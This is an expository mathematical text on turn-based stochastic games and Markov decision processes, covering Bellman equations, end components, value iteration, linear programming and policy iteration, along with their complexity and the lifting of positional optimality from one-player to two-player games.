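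Finding an equilibrium with particular payoffs is much harder than testing a given profile. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* proves that no algorithm can always decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which a given player wins almost surely. If all strategies must be positional, the problem is typically NP-complete. There are then finitely many profiles, and we can check a guess by solving one MDP for each player. Without this restriction, an equilibrium may need an arbitrarily large amount of memory, and in some games every equilibrium in which the first player wins almost surely needs infinite memory.

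Best responses also help prove that equilibria exist. *The Modified Stochastic Games* (2017) fixes the memoryless strategies of all players but one, studies the resulting MDP, and applies a fixed-point theorem to find strategies that are best responses to each other. Zhu and Lin use the same approach to show that for every K, a game with discounted payoffs has a Nash equilibrium in which each player looks back at most K steps.

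### Identity, reduction or analogy

Garrido-Merchán distinguishes three things people can mean when they say that a game is an MDP:

- In a definitional identity, the two models are the same mathematical object under different names.
- In an exact reduction, the models differ, but a theorem translates one into the other and preserves values and solutions.
- In a structural analogy, the models look alike, but the translation doesn't preserve the solutions or needs an assumption that may be false.

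The same claim can move from one category to another when its conditions change:

| Claim | Category |
|---|---|
| A stochastic game with one player is an MDP | definitional identity |
| A player whose opponents have fixed strategies faces an MDP | exact reduction |
| Players with a shared payoff face one MDP if a central planner chooses for all of them | exact reduction |
| Players with a shared payoff face one MDP even if they choose separately | structural analogy |
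| A player whose opponents are still learning faces an MDP | structural analogy |

Some models called MDPs are two-player games. In a robust MDP, the planner knows only a range for each probability and prepares for the worst case. Suppose one action earns 10 with a probability between 0.6 and 0.9, and another earns 10 with probability exactly 0.7. A planner who uses the midpoint of the range, 0.75, prefers the first action, but a robust planner prefers the second because it earns 7 on average, while the first could average as little as 6. Garrido-Merchán notes that if the uncertainty at each action is independent of the uncertainty at the others, this is exactly a zero-sum game in which an adversary sees the action and then chooses the probabilities.

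### When the other players are still learning

Reinforcement learning researchers often treat the other players as part of the environment and let each player learn separately. Michael Littman's *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (1994) observed that this approach treats the other players' behaviour as fixed. If the others are learning too, their strategies change, and so do the transition probabilities and rewards that each player faces.

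In matching pennies, where Max wants the choices to match, players who take turns switching to a best response go in a cycle. If both start with heads, Min switches to tails, Max switches to tails, Min switches back to heads, and Max does the same. After four changes they are back where they started. Each change is optimal in the MDP that the player faces at the time, but the opponent's next change creates a different MDP.

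Garrido-Merchán describes several consequences for learning programs. The optimal values a program is trying to estimate keep changing, so even unlimited data may not make its estimates converge. Its old stored experience comes from opponents who have since changed how they play. The values it learns are averages over the opponents' past strategies and may not be the values of any single game.

One remedy is to include the opponents' learning in the state. A fixed learning rule is a history-dependent strategy, so the player still faces an MDP if the states include whatever the rule depends on. The player usually can't see this information, and so faces a partially observable MDP instead. Another option, in a repeated game, is to use a no-regret method instead of looking for an optimal strategy. Such a method ensures that in the long run the player does about as well on average as the best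 single action would have done against the opponents' actual moves.

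## How are the value and the best strategy of a Markov decision process found?

One way to solve a Markov decision process is to try every positional strategy. Fixing one turns the process into a Markov chain, and solving a system of linear equations gives the probability of reaching the target. But with 30 decision vertices and two exits at each, there are 2³⁰ positional strategies, more than a billion. Faster methods use equations that relate the value of each vertex to the values of its successors.

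In the example below, Max owns both a and b in the six-vertex arena and wants the token to reach t.

### The Bellman equations

The value equations introduced with stopping games are also called Bellman equations, after Richard Bellman, whose *Dynamic Programming* (1957) made such equations a standard tool for planning in stages. With no Min player, they are x(t) = 1, x(v) = max x(w) at a Max vertex v, and x(v) = Σ p(w | v) x(w) at a chance vertex v, where w runs over the successors of v.

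A solution gives every vertex a number from 0 to 1. The values form a solution, and no other solution is smaller at any vertex. To prove this, let xₙ(v) be Max's highest probability of reaching t from v within n moves.

1. With no moves left, Max wins only at t, so x₀(t) = 1 and x₀ is 0 everywhere else. With n + 1 moves left, Max uses one and then has n, so putting xₙ into the right-hand sides gives xₙ₊₁.
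2. An extra move never hurts, so xₙ(v) never falls as n grows. It can't exceed 1, so it has a limit x*(v). Maxima and weighted averages of finitely many numbers change continuously, so x* solves the equations.
3. The limit is the value. Max can achieve every xₙ(v), so the value is at least x*(v). And the probability that a given strategy reaches t is the limit of its probabilities of doing so within n moves, none of which exceeds x*(v).
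4. Let y be any solution. Then x₀ ≤ y at every vertex. If xₙ ≤ y everywhere, the right-hand sides for xₙ are at most those for y, so xₙ₊₁ ≤ y too. In the limit, x* ≤ y.

Step 4 also works if y isn't a solution, as long as y(t) = 1, no y(v) is negative and each y(v) is at least as large as its right-hand side.

This explains why, of the solutions x(a) = x(b) = y found earlier for every y from 2/3 to 1, only y = 2/3 gives the true values.

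The larger solutions give the values for a different objective. Suppose Max gets 1 for reaching t and y for moving between a and b forever. If y is above 2/3, Max prefers to circle, and the values are the solution with that y. With y = 1, Max gets 1 unless the play reaches s. The equations relate each vertex only to its successors, so they do not determine the value of circling forever. For reachability that value is 0, and taking the least solution ensures this.

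### End components

The cause of the extra solutions is that Max can stay on a and b forever. An end component is a nonempty set U of vertices with three properties:

- every edge from a chance vertex in U leads into U;
- every Max vertex in U has at least one edge into U;
- the token can get from any vertex of U to any other without leaving U.

The end components of the example are {a, b}, {t} and {s}. The set {a, c} isn't one, because the draw at c can send the token to t or s.

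Max can keep the token in an end component forever and almost surely make it visit every vertex there infinitely often, for instance by choosing at random among the edges that stay inside. Conversely, under any strategy, the vertices that the token visits infinitely often almost surely form an end component. Almost every play is fair, as shown earlier, so every edge from a chance vertex in this set stays in the set. The other two properties hold because, from some point on, the token moves only among these vertices.

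If two end components overlap, their union is an end component as well. The maximal ones are therefore disjoint, and a simple procedure finds them:

1. Split the graph into strongly connected components, the largest sets in which the token could get from any vertex to any other.
2. Delete every chance vertex with an edge out of its component, and every Max vertex with no edge inside its component.
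3. Repeat until there is nothing to delete.

In the example, the first split gives {a, b, c}, {d}, {t} and {s}. The procedure deletes c and d, and the second split gives {a, b}, {t} and {s}.

All vertices of an end component have the same value, since Max can almost surely get from any of them to any other. We can therefore collapse the component into a single Max vertex that keeps only the edges leading out. If no edges lead out and t isn't inside, the new vertex is a losing sink.

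Collapsing a and b into a vertex m leaves

x(m) = max(x(c), x(d)), x(c) = 1/2 + x(m)/4, x(d) = 3/5.

If x(m) were 3/5, then x(c) would be 13/20, which is larger, so x(m) couldn't be the maximum. Hence the only solution is x(m) = x(c) = 2/3.

Collapsing every maximal end component restores uniqueness in any finite MDP. The collapsed MDP has no end components except t and the losing sinks, because any other would have been part of a larger one in the original arena. The token therefore almost surely reaches t or a losing sink, whatever Max does. This makes the collapsed MDP a stopping game, so the earlier contraction argument applies.

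### From parity to reachability

End components can also be used to reduce parity objectives to reachability objectives. Costas Courcoubetis and Mihalis Yannakakis used a reduction of this kind in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* (1995) to check probabilistic programs against ω-regular specifications. Luca de Alfaro formulated the reduction in terms of end components in his thesis, *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Systems* (1997).

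An end component is winning if its largest priority is even. Max's best chance of meeting the parity objective equals Max's best chance of reaching a winning end component. Once there, Max can almost surely visit all its vertices infinitely often, and so win. Max has no other way to win with positive probability, because the set of vertices visited infinitely often is almost surely an end component, and Max wins only if the largest priority in that set is even.

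An algorithm can find the winning end components by taking each even priority k in turn. For each k, it deletes all vertices with a higher priority, finds the maximal end components of what is left, and keeps those that contain a vertex of priority k.

Suppose b and t have priority 2 and every other vertex has priority 1. Then {a, b} and {t} are winning, so the value is 1 at a and b, 3/4 at c and 3/5 at d. The Bellman equations for reaching t give these same values when y = 1. If b has priority 1 instead, only {t} is winning, and the value at a is again 2/3.

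### Why a positional strategy is enough

Knowing the values does not immediately give a good strategy. In the reachability example, a, b and c all have value 2/3. Both edges out of a attain the maximum in the Bellman equation, and so does the edge from b to a. But if Max picks the edges from a to b and from b to a, the token moves between a and b forever, and Max wins with probability 0.

An optimal positional strategy exists, but Max has to break ties by progress towards t. An edge from a Max vertex is called tight if it leads to a vertex of the same value.

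1. Let W be the set of vertices that have positive value but no path to t made of tight edges and chance edges. Suppose W is not empty.
2. Every tight edge from W leads back into W, and every chance edge from W leads into W or to a vertex of value 0. Otherwise there would be a path to t.
3. Multiply all the values in W by 1 − ε. If ε is small enough, the right-hand sides in W shrink by the same factor, because edges that aren't tight lead to strictly smaller values. Elsewhere, the right-hand sides can only fall. By step 4 of the earlier proof, the reduced numbers are still at least the true values, which is a contradiction. So W is empty.
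4. At each Max vertex of positive value, let Max always take a tight edge that begins a shortest path of this kind. From anywhere with positive value, the token then follows a shortest path all the way to t with at least some fixed positive probability. It therefore almost surely reaches either t or a vertex of value 0.
5. The expected value of the token's position stays the same throughout, since tight edges preserve the value and draws average it. It starts at the value of the first vertex, and in the limit it equals the probability of reaching t. The strategy therefore achieves the value.

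In the example, c is one move from t, a is two moves away through c, and b is three moves away. Max moves from b to a and from a to c.

When a single player wants to avoid t, any edge that attains the minimum is an optimal choice. Choosing one such edge at each of the player's vertices gives a Markov chain, and the values solve its linear equations. The chain's probabilities of reaching t are the least solution of those equations, so they can't be higher than the values. With discounted payoffs, the equations have only one solution, so either player can choose any of the tied best edges.

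Parity objectives also have optimal positional strategies. Outside the winning end components, Max follows the strategy for reaching them. Inside one, Max always heads for a vertex with the largest priority. This works even if winning end components overlap, because their union is winning too.

### Value iteration

Value iteration computes the sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on from the proof above. In the example, it gives:

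| Round | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 3/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 5/8 | 3/5 |
| 4 | 5/8 | 3/5 | 13/20 | 3/5 |
| 5 | 13/20 | 5/8 | 21/32 | 3/5 |

With three moves left at a, Max does best to go through b and d, which wins with probability 3/5. Going through c wins with probability only 1/2, because there isn't time for a second attempt. From round 4 onwards, c is the better choice.

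In the odd rounds, the numbers at c are 1/2, 5/8, 21/32 and so on, the same as if Max always moved from a to c. They fall short of 2/3 by 1/6, 1/24 and 1/96, so the error shrinks by a factor of four every two rounds.

Many programs stop when the estimates barely change from one round to the next, which is unsafe because the estimates can still be far from the true values. For example, a chance vertex might send the token to t and to s with probability one in a million each, and otherwise back to itself. Its value is 1/2, but the first round raises the estimate only from 0 to 0.000001. A program that stops when the change is below 0.00001 would stop there, although it takes nearly two million rounds to get within 0.01 of the true value.

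Value iteration can also converge slowly when no probability is tiny. Put 30 fair coins in a row, where heads moves the token one place forward and tails sends it back to the first coin. The token needs 30 heads in a row to reach the target, which takes 2³¹ − 2 flips on average, more than two billion. The value is 1, but value iteration needs on the order of two billion rounds to get close. Chatterjee, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithms for Linear Equations*, refine the analysis of value iteration for reachability by using the spectral gap, which measures how fast the probability of still being undecided falls to zero.

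A safe way to decide when to stop is to compute a second sequence that approaches the value from above. Serge Haddad and Benjamin Monmege proposed this in *Reachability in MDPs* (2014). The second sequence uses the same equations but starts at 1 everywhere except at the losing sinks. It never falls below the true values, so the error is at most the gap between the two sequences.

In the original example this fails, because the upper numbers at a and b stay at 1 forever, each supporting the other. After collapsing a and b into m, both sequences converge to the same limit. At c they give:

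| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 13/20 | 11/16 |
| 5 | 53/80 | 43/64 |

After five rounds, the value at c must lie between 0.6625 and 0.6719. The two-sided method shows when convergence is slow but doesn't speed it up. With the 30 coins, the upper bound is 1 from the start, and the lower bound takes billions of rounds to get close to 1.

### Linear programming

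A linear programme asks for the smallest or largest value of a linear expression subject to linear inequalities. Alan Manne applied this to sequential decisions in 1960. For reachability, we replace each maximum in the Bellman equations by one inequality per edge. In the example, we minimise

x(a) + x(b) + x(c) + x(d)

subject to

- x(a) ≥ x(b) and x(a) ≥ x(c);
- x(b) ≥ x(a) and x(b) ≥ x(d);
- x(c) ≥ 1/2 + x(a)/4;
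- x(d) ≥ 3/5.

In general, we also require every x(v) to be at least 0. Numbers that satisfy these conditions are at least as large as the right-hand sides of their Bellman equations, so by step 4 they are at least as large as the true values. The true values also satisfy the conditions, so they are the unique minimum. We don't need to collapse end components first, because minimising rules out the larger solutions.

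Here we can solve the programme by hand. The inequalities give x(a) ≥ x(c) ≥ 1/2 + x(a)/4, so x(a) ≥ 2/3. The minimum total is 13/5, with x equal to 2/3 at a, b and c and 3/5 at d. The false solution with y = 1 has a larger total of 3.35.

Every linear programme has a companion, its dual, with the same optimal value. For an MDP, the unknowns of the dual are the average numbers of times that the token uses each edge. Let the token start at a, and write f(ac) for the average number of moves from a to c, and so on. Everything that leaves a vertex must have arrived there or started there:

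- at a: f(ab) + f(ac) = 1 + f(ba) + f(ac)/4;
- at b: f(ba) + f(bd) = f(ab).

Each move to c wins at once with probability 1/2, and each move to d with probability 3/5, so we maximise f(ac)/2 + 3f(bd)/5. Adding the two equations gives 3f(ac)/4 + f(bd) = 1. Using only c gives f(ac) = 4/3 and a result of 2/3, while using only d gives f(bd) = 1 and a result of 3/5. No mixture does better than 2/3. This equals the lower limit on x(a) from the first programme, so both solutions are optimal.

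### Policy iteration

Ronald Howard's *Dynamic Programming and Markov Processes* (1960) introduced policy iteration, which improves a positional strategy step by step. (A policy is another word for a strategy.) Each round has two parts:

1. Compute the probability of reaching t from every vertex under the current strategy, by solving linear equations.
2. At each Max vertex, switch to the successor with the highest probability, but only if it is strictly better than the current one.

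The method stops when there is nothing to switch. Starting with the strategy that moves from a to b and from b to d, it finds the best strategy in the example after two switches:

| Strategy | a | b | c | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to b, b to d | 3/5 | 3/5 | 13/20 | at a, to c |
| a to c, b to d | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 | at b, to a |
| a to c, b to a | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | none |

Each switch must be a strict improvement. In the last row, b and c both have value 2/3, but switching from c to b at a would make the token circle forever.

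If the strategy is switched only at vertices where this strictly raises the probability of reaching t, no vertex gets worse. As the token moves under the new strategy, the old probability (the chance of reaching t from its current vertex under the old strategy) never falls on average, and it rises on average at every switched vertex. If the new strategy can trap the token in an end component without t, the old probabilities there must be constant, because the average can't keep rising while the token revisits the same vertices. The component therefore contains no switched vertices, so the old strategy also trapped the token there and the old probabilities are 0. From any other vertex, the token almost surely ends at t or in such a trap, so its probability of reaching t is at least what it was.

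Each round improves at least one vertex, so no strategy comes up twice. Since there are finitely many positional strategies, the method eventually stops. The final strategy's probabilities then solve the Bellman equations. They are at most the values, because a strategy achieves them, and at least the values, because the values are the least solution. So the final strategy is optimal.

For other payoffs, only the evaluation changes. With a discount factor λ, the expected total from v is the expected value of the next weight plus λ times the total from the next vertex. With a mean payoff, Lu and colleagues solve a linear system to compute two numbers for each vertex. The gain is the long-run average, and the bias compares vertices by the weight collected on the way to that average. If a play from a vertex collects a weight of 5 once and then enters a loop of weight 0, the vertex has gain 0,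 like the loop, but its bias is 5 higher.

In the discounted case, policy iteration is closely related to the simplex method, an algorithm for linear programmes. The points that satisfy the conditions of the flow programme form a many-dimensional solid. Its corners correspond to positional strategies, and a simplex step along an edge changes the strategy at one vertex. Under Dantzig's rule, the simplex method changes the choice only at the vertex with the largest immediate improvement, then evaluates the strategy again. Howard's version of policy iteration changes the choice at all improvable vertices at once.

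### How many steps the methods need

Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that the ellipsoid method solves linear programmes in polynomial time. An MDP's linear programme has one unknown per vertex and, apart from the sign conditions, at most one inequality per edge, so the method finds the exact values of any MDP with reachability or discounted payoffs in polynomial time. It does the same for mean payoffs, using a linear programme for the gain and bias. The end-component reduction extends the result to parity objectives.

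As Huiberts explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, the ellipsoid method is only weakly polynomial, meaning that its number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of bits in the data. Two MDPs with the same graph could therefore take very different numbers of operations because one has probabilities with more digits. A strongly polynomial algorithm uses a number of operations that depends only on the size of the graph, and it keeps the numbers it works with to a manageable length.

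For discounted MDPs, Yinyu Ye gave an interior-point algorithm in 2005 whose number of operations depends only on the graph and the discount factor. In 2011 Ye proved the same kind of bound for Howard's policy iteration and Dantzig's rule, so both are strongly polynomial if the discount factor is fixed. Bruno Scherrer later found a short proof of such a bound for Howard's method. The proof uses the loss of a choice, which is how much Max gives up by making that choice once and playing optimally afterwards.

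1. Each round reduces the largest shortfall from the optimal payoff by at least a factor of λ, as a round of value iteration would.
2. Let G be the largest loss among the current strategy's choices. The shortfall is at most G + λG + λ²G + … = G/(1 − λ). After k rounds it is at most λᵏG/(1 − λ).
3. Any strategy that still includes the choice with loss G has a shortfall of at least G. Once λᵏ is less than 1 − λ, the shortfall is smaller than that, so this choice has disappeared for good.

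At least one bad choice disappears permanently within 22 rounds for λ = 0.9, and within 459 for λ = 0.99. There are only as many choices as edges, so the total number of rounds is limited whatever the weights and probabilities. *Randomization for Faster Exact Optimization of Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Graur, Sidford and Tu, 2026) gives faster strongly polynomial algorithms by reducing exact solution to two easier tasks, evaluating given strategies and approximating the optimal values.

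These bounds are little help when λ is very close to 1. Writing down λ = 1 − 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes about 100 bits, but the bound on the number of rounds is then above 2¹⁰⁰. Such discount factors can come up when solving a mean-payoff MDP by choosing λ close enough to 1 that an optimal strategy for the discounted payoff is also optimal for the mean payoff. Lu and colleagues cite a result by Boros and others that λ may have to be exponentially close to 1 for this, even with one player and one chance vertex.

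On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, one of several results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. This settled a long-standing open question in optimisation. Since the values of an MDP are the solution of a linear programme, they can now be found exactly in a number of operations that is polynomial in the size of the graph. The bound no longer depends on the discount factor, the probabilities or the weights. For reachability, comparing the values and finding shortest paths then gives an optimal strategy with little extra work.

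### Where policy iteration is slow

The linear-programming result does not bound the running time of policy iteration. John Fearnley proved in 2010 that Howard's method can need exponentially many rounds on MDPs with mean payoff, and Hollanders and others extended this to discounted MDPs in 2012. Both constructions rely on chance. For deterministic MDPs, which have no chance vertices, the known examples needed only quadratically many rounds, so it was still possible that Howard's method was strongly polynomial there.

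Zhong and Ye (2026) ruled this out in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* by building deterministic discounted MDPs, with at most two actions per state, on which policy iteration imitates a binary counter. Certain states represent the bits, and the action chosen at each one stands for 0 or 1. The weights ensure that a bit changes to 1 only when all lower bits are already 1, and that the gain from this change exceeds the loss from resetting the lower bits to 0. Policy iteration therefore counts through every number the bits can represent.

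A counter with d bits takes 118d + 9 states in the basic version, so a 30-bit counter has 3,549 states and runs for more than a billion rounds. Writing down an MDP with n states in this construction takes on the order of n² bits, so the method isn't even weakly polynomial. This is consistent with Ye's earlier bound, because the discount factor in the construction is exponentially close to 1.

Zhong and Ye also compare Howard's method with Dantzig's rule, which Ian Post and Ye had proved strongly polynomial for deterministic discounted MDPs in 2015. For N states, the results are:

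| Payoff | Weights | Howard's method, worst case | Dantzig's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| discounted | any | exponential in N | strongly polynomial |
| discounted | whole numbers from 0 to 88 | at least exponential in (N/log N)^(1/4) | strongly polynomial |
| mean payoff | any | exponential in N | strongly polynomial |
| mean payoff | whole numbers from 0 up, with on the order of log N bits | strongly polynomial | strongly polynomial |

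For mean payoff, Dantzig's rule here means a version that uses gains and biases. When switches are made everywhere at once, each relies on evaluations that the others make obsolete. Zhong and Ye call the resulting inefficiency the "price" of algorithmic anarchy. The contrast is surprising because simultaneous switching seems more efficient than making one change at a time.

Deterministic discounted MDPs can be solved another way, in polynomially many operations for every discount factor. Under a positional strategy, the token takes at most n − 1 moves to reach a cycle of at most n moves, where n is the number of vertices, and then repeats the cycle forever. Lu and colleagues compute the best discounted reward for a walk of each length up to n between each pair of vertices. For each start, they then compare the at most n³ ways to combine one of these walks from that start with a closed walk,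 repeated forever, from the vertex where the first walk ends.

The slow examples for deterministic MDPs also depend on the exact weights. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026), in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*, add a small independent random error to every weight in a deterministic game and prove that variants of policy iteration then take polynomial time on average. Deterministic MDPs are the one-player case of these games. Miranda Christ and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 2023 that policy iteration can still take more than polynomial time on randomly perturbed MDPs with chance vertices.

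OpenAI's November release also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which the number of edges needed to get from any corner of a many-dimensional solid to any other is at most a polynomial in the solid's dimension and number of faces. Huiberts concludes that a simplex method that only moves from corner to corner can't be polynomial for all linear programmes. Distance isn't the obstacle in discounted MDPs, where any two positional strategies differ at no more than n vertices, so at most n switches lead from one to the other.

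Max can always reach an optimal strategy through switches that are all improvements. If the current strategy is not already optimal, switching to the optimal choice at some vertex where the two differ must improve it, since otherwise the optimal strategy would be no better than the current one. Max never has to undo such a switch, so n of them are enough. But Max can't distinguish these switches from other improvements without knowing the optimal strategy, and may have to reverse many choices later.

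## Which facts about one player carry over to two?

A Markov decision process always has a value, because its value is the best that its one player can achieve. That player also has an optimal positional strategy for reachability, parity and discounted payoffs. Neither fact is obvious with two players, because the lower and upper values could differ, and a player might need memory to respond to the opponent's earlier moves.

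### Why the game has a value

In 1998 Donald Martin proved that the lower and upper values are equal whenever the payoff is bounded and Borel measurable. The theorem allows simultaneous moves, so it includes turn-based games as a special case. Maitra and Sudderth, in *Stochastic Games with Borel Payoffs*, give a short proof for payoffs between 0 and 1. They replace the stochastic game with a game without chance, in which Max makes claims about the payoff and Min challenges them. In the turn-based case, it works like this:

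1. Max begins with a claim v at the start vertex.
2. At each vertex, Max assigns a new claim, a number from 0 to 1, to every successor. At a Max vertex, the largest new claim must be at least the current one. At a Min vertex, the smallest must be, and at a chance vertex, the weighted average must be.
3. Min picks the next vertex, whoever owns the current one. The claim that Max assigned to it becomes the current claim.
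4. Max wins if the payoff of the play is at least the lower limit of the claims.

An earlier theorem of Martin's, from 1975, guarantees that one of the players has a winning strategy in this new game. The value of the stochastic game is the supremum of the numbers v for which Max wins.

If Max wins with v, then Max can guarantee v in the stochastic game by always moving to the successor with the largest claim. Whatever Min does, the claims then never fall on average, so their expected limit is at least v, and the payoff is at least that limit. If Min wins with v, then Min can keep the expected payoff to at most v + δ for every δ > 0, though the proof is longer.

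In the six-vertex example, suppose Max starts at a with the claim 2/3 − ε. Max assigns the same claim to c and 0 to b. At c, Max claims 1 at t and 0 at s, so a claim of 2/3 − 4ε at a is enough. Each return to a multiplies the shortfall from 2/3 by four, so the claim soon drops to 0, and then Max can't lose. But if Max starts with exactly 2/3, the claim at a never drops, and Min wins by sending the token back from c forever. The supremum of the claims with which Max can win is therefore 2/3.

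The proof doesn't show how to compute the value, and the strategies it constructs can depend on the whole history. *Stochastic Games with General Payoff Functions* extends the technique to any finite number of players. For every ε > 0, each player has a strategy that secures that player's lower value to within ε after every history.

### A value without an optimal strategy

In the earlier example where Max keeps waiting, no strategy achieves the value. With a general payoff, this can also happen on a finite arena. Suppose Max owns a vertex with a loop and an exit to a sink, and the payoff is 1 − 1/n if Max leaves on the nth move and 0 if Max never leaves. The value is 1, but every strategy yields less.

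So some payoffs have no optimal strategies, let alone positional ones. We would like to know whether studying one player at a time is enough to recognise the payoffs that do have them.

### The lifting theorem

Gimbert and Zielonka prove that we can. Let every edge carry a label, such as a weight or a priority, and let the payoff depend only on the sequence of labels. Suppose that this condition holds:

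- In every finite one-player stochastic game with this payoff, the player has an optimal positional strategy, whether that player is Max or Min.

Then both players have optimal positional strategies in every finite two-player zero-sum stochastic game with this payoff.

The payoff cannot depend on the vertices because the proof copies them. *Positional Determinacy with Colored Vertices* (2026) studies a similar theorem for games without chance, with labels on the vertices.

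A vertex controlled by a player has one fewer spare choice than it has exits, and the proof is by induction on the total number of spare choices. If at most one player has spare choices, the condition applies directly. Otherwise, let w be a Max vertex with at least two exits, and suppose the theorem holds for all games with fewer spare choices.

1. For each exit x of w, let Gₓ be the game in which x is the only exit from w. It has fewer spare choices, so Max and Min have optimal positional strategies σₓ and τₓ in it.
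2. Make one copy of the rest of the arena for each exit, with all copies sharing w. When the token leaves w through x, it enters copy x and stays there until it returns to w. Its position therefore shows which exit Max took last.
3. Let Min follow τₓ in copy x. This leaves Max with a one-player game on the enlarged arena. By the condition, Max has an optimal positional strategy there, which always takes the same exit from w. Call this exit e.
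4. Now start in copy e, and let Max always take e and otherwise follow σₑ. The token never enters another copy, so this is a play of Gₑ, and Min can't do better than τₑ.
5. Max can't do better either. Against Min's strategy, nothing beats Max's strategy from step 3. That strategy always takes e, so it is also a strategy for Gₑ, where σₑ does at least as well against τₑ.

Apart from the names of the vertices, plays that start in copy e are the same as plays of the original game. Max's strategy is therefore optimal and positional in the original game too. Min's strategy is also optimal, but in the original arena Min has to remember which exit Max last took from w. Repeating the argument at a Min vertex gives Min a positional strategy. Players can combine optimal strategies from different pairs, as noted earlier, so the two positional strategies are optimal together.

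Step 3 depends on the one-player condition, which ensures that Max gains nothing by switching between exits on different visits to w. Checking the condition on one-player versions of the original arena isn't enough, because the enlarged arena is a different graph. If the original arena has ten vertices and three exits at w, for instance, the enlarged one has 28 vertices.

### Solving the six-vertex game

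Max has two positional strategies in the six-vertex example, and so does Min. Fixing one for each player leaves a Markov chain, with these probabilities of reaching t:

| Max's move at a | Min's move at b | From a | From b | From c | From d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| to c | to d | 2/3 | 3/5 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| to c | to a | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
| to b | to d | 3/5 | 3/5 | 13/20 | 3/5 |
| to b | to a | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 3/5 |

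The first row gives the values, including the 2/3 at a and 3/5 at b found earlier. If Min switches to a, Max's chance from b rises. If Max switches to b, the chances from a and c fall, and the chance from b stays the same. More complicated strategies can't help either player, because a player whose opponent uses a positional strategy faces an MDP and has a positional best response.

The value equations confirm this result. With Min at b, they are

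x(a) = max(x(b), x(c)), x(b) = min(x(a), x(d)), x(c) = 1/2 + x(a)/4, x(d) = 3/5.

When Max owned both a and b, each could take a false value from the other. Now x(b) is at most 3/5, while x(a) ≥ x(c) = 1/2 + x(a)/4 gives x(a) ≥ 2/3. The maximum at a must therefore come from c, and the only solution is x(a) = x(c) = 2/3 and x(b) = x(d) = 3/5.

The example also shows why the proof has to split the arena twice. Splitting at a gives one arena where Max can only move from a to b, and another where Max can only move from a to c. In the first, Min returns the token from b to a forever. In the second, Min moves it from b to d. The combined strategy sends the token back to a if Max moved it to b, but moves it to d if the play started at b. This holds Max to 2/3 from a and 3/5 from b, but it requires Min to remember how the token got to b. Splitting at b instead gives Min the positional strategy of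 always moving to d.

### Which payoffs meet the condition?

Reachability, discounted-sum and parity payoffs satisfy the one-player condition, as shown in the previous section. Both players therefore have optimal positional strategies in two-player stochastic games with any of these payoffs.

For mean payoff, Gimbert and Zielonka use one-player results by K.-J. Bierth (1987), who averaged the weights along each play, and Cyrus Derman (1962), who averaged the expected weights. Positional strategies are optimal in both versions of the two-player game, and both ways of averaging give the same expected payoff for such strategies, so the two versions have the same value. Using upper or lower limits also gives the same value, because the averages almost surely converge in a finite Markov chain.

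In 2007 Gimbert found a convenient test for new payoffs. Max has an optimal positional strategy in every MDP if the payoff has two properties:

- It is shift-invariant, which means that removing a finite part from the beginning of a play doesn't change the payoff.
- It is submixing, which means that interleaving two sequences of labels never gives a higher payoff than the better of the two.

Parity passes the test because the largest recurring priority of two interleaved sequences is the larger of their two largest recurring priorities, so it can be even only if at least one of those is even. Mean payoff passes with upper limits but fails with lower limits. The two opposite plans from the earlier coin-toss example each have lower limit 0, but interleaving them step by step gives an average of 1/2. Positional strategies are still optimal with lower limits, so the test is sufficient but not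 necessary for their optimality.

Some natural preferences fail the one-player condition. Suppose a player considers one play at least as good as another if its running total of weights is at least as large from some point on. The player can choose between a cycle with weights 0, 1, 1, 0 and a cycle with weights 1, 0, 0, 1. The first cycle's total is smaller after one move and larger after three, and this repeats forever. Neither cycle is at least as good as the other, so the player has no optimal strategy.

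### Both players' one-player games matter

Gimbert and Zielonka also prove a version of the theorem for games without chance. Suppose each edge in such a game is labelled 0 or 1, and Max wins if the sequence of labels eventually repeats some finite block forever. When Max plays alone, every positional strategy wins, because the token eventually goes round a cycle forever.

When Min is added, each round starts with Min taking a path labelled 0 or 00 to a Max vertex, and Max then takes a path labelled 001 or 01 back. Max can win by making every round 0001, but this requires remembering what Min did. If Max uses a positional strategy, Min can choose between 0 and 00 in an order that never becomes periodic. Max's side of the condition holds here, but Min's fails because Min, playing alone, needs infinite memory to avoid periodic sequences.

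For some objectives, it is enough to check the games that one of the two players plays alone. *Half-Positional Objectives Recognized by Deterministic Büchi Automata* (2022) proves this for games without chance when a deterministic Büchi automaton can recognise the winning plays. If positional strategies suffice for a player with such an objective when playing alone on finite arenas, they also suffice against an opponent, even on infinite arenas. *Positional ω-regular languages* (2024) extends this result to all ω-regular objectives and proves that it fails for objectives in general.

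### Theorems without chance are not enough

Suppose a fair coin replaces Min in the periodic-sequence game. Max is the only player, but still needs to remember whether the coin produced 0 or 00. A positional strategy wins with probability 0, while a strategy with memory wins surely. So even when positional strategies are enough for a player alone on a graph, they may not be enough in an MDP.

Gimbert and Zielonka give a more natural example, which they credit to Florian Horn. In a weak parity game, Max wins if the largest priority that ever occurs is even, whether or not it recurs. Without chance, both players have optimal positional strategies. In the example, Max owns a vertex of priority 1 and can either wait there or try. Trying leads to a vertex of priority 2 or 3, with probability 1/2 each, and then back to Max's vertex.

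Max should try exactly once, which wins with probability 1/2. Every memoryless strategy wins with probability 0. Max never sees priority 2 if he never tries. If he always tries, he almost surely sees priority 3 eventually, and the same is true if he tosses a coin on every visit, because he then almost surely tries infinitely often.

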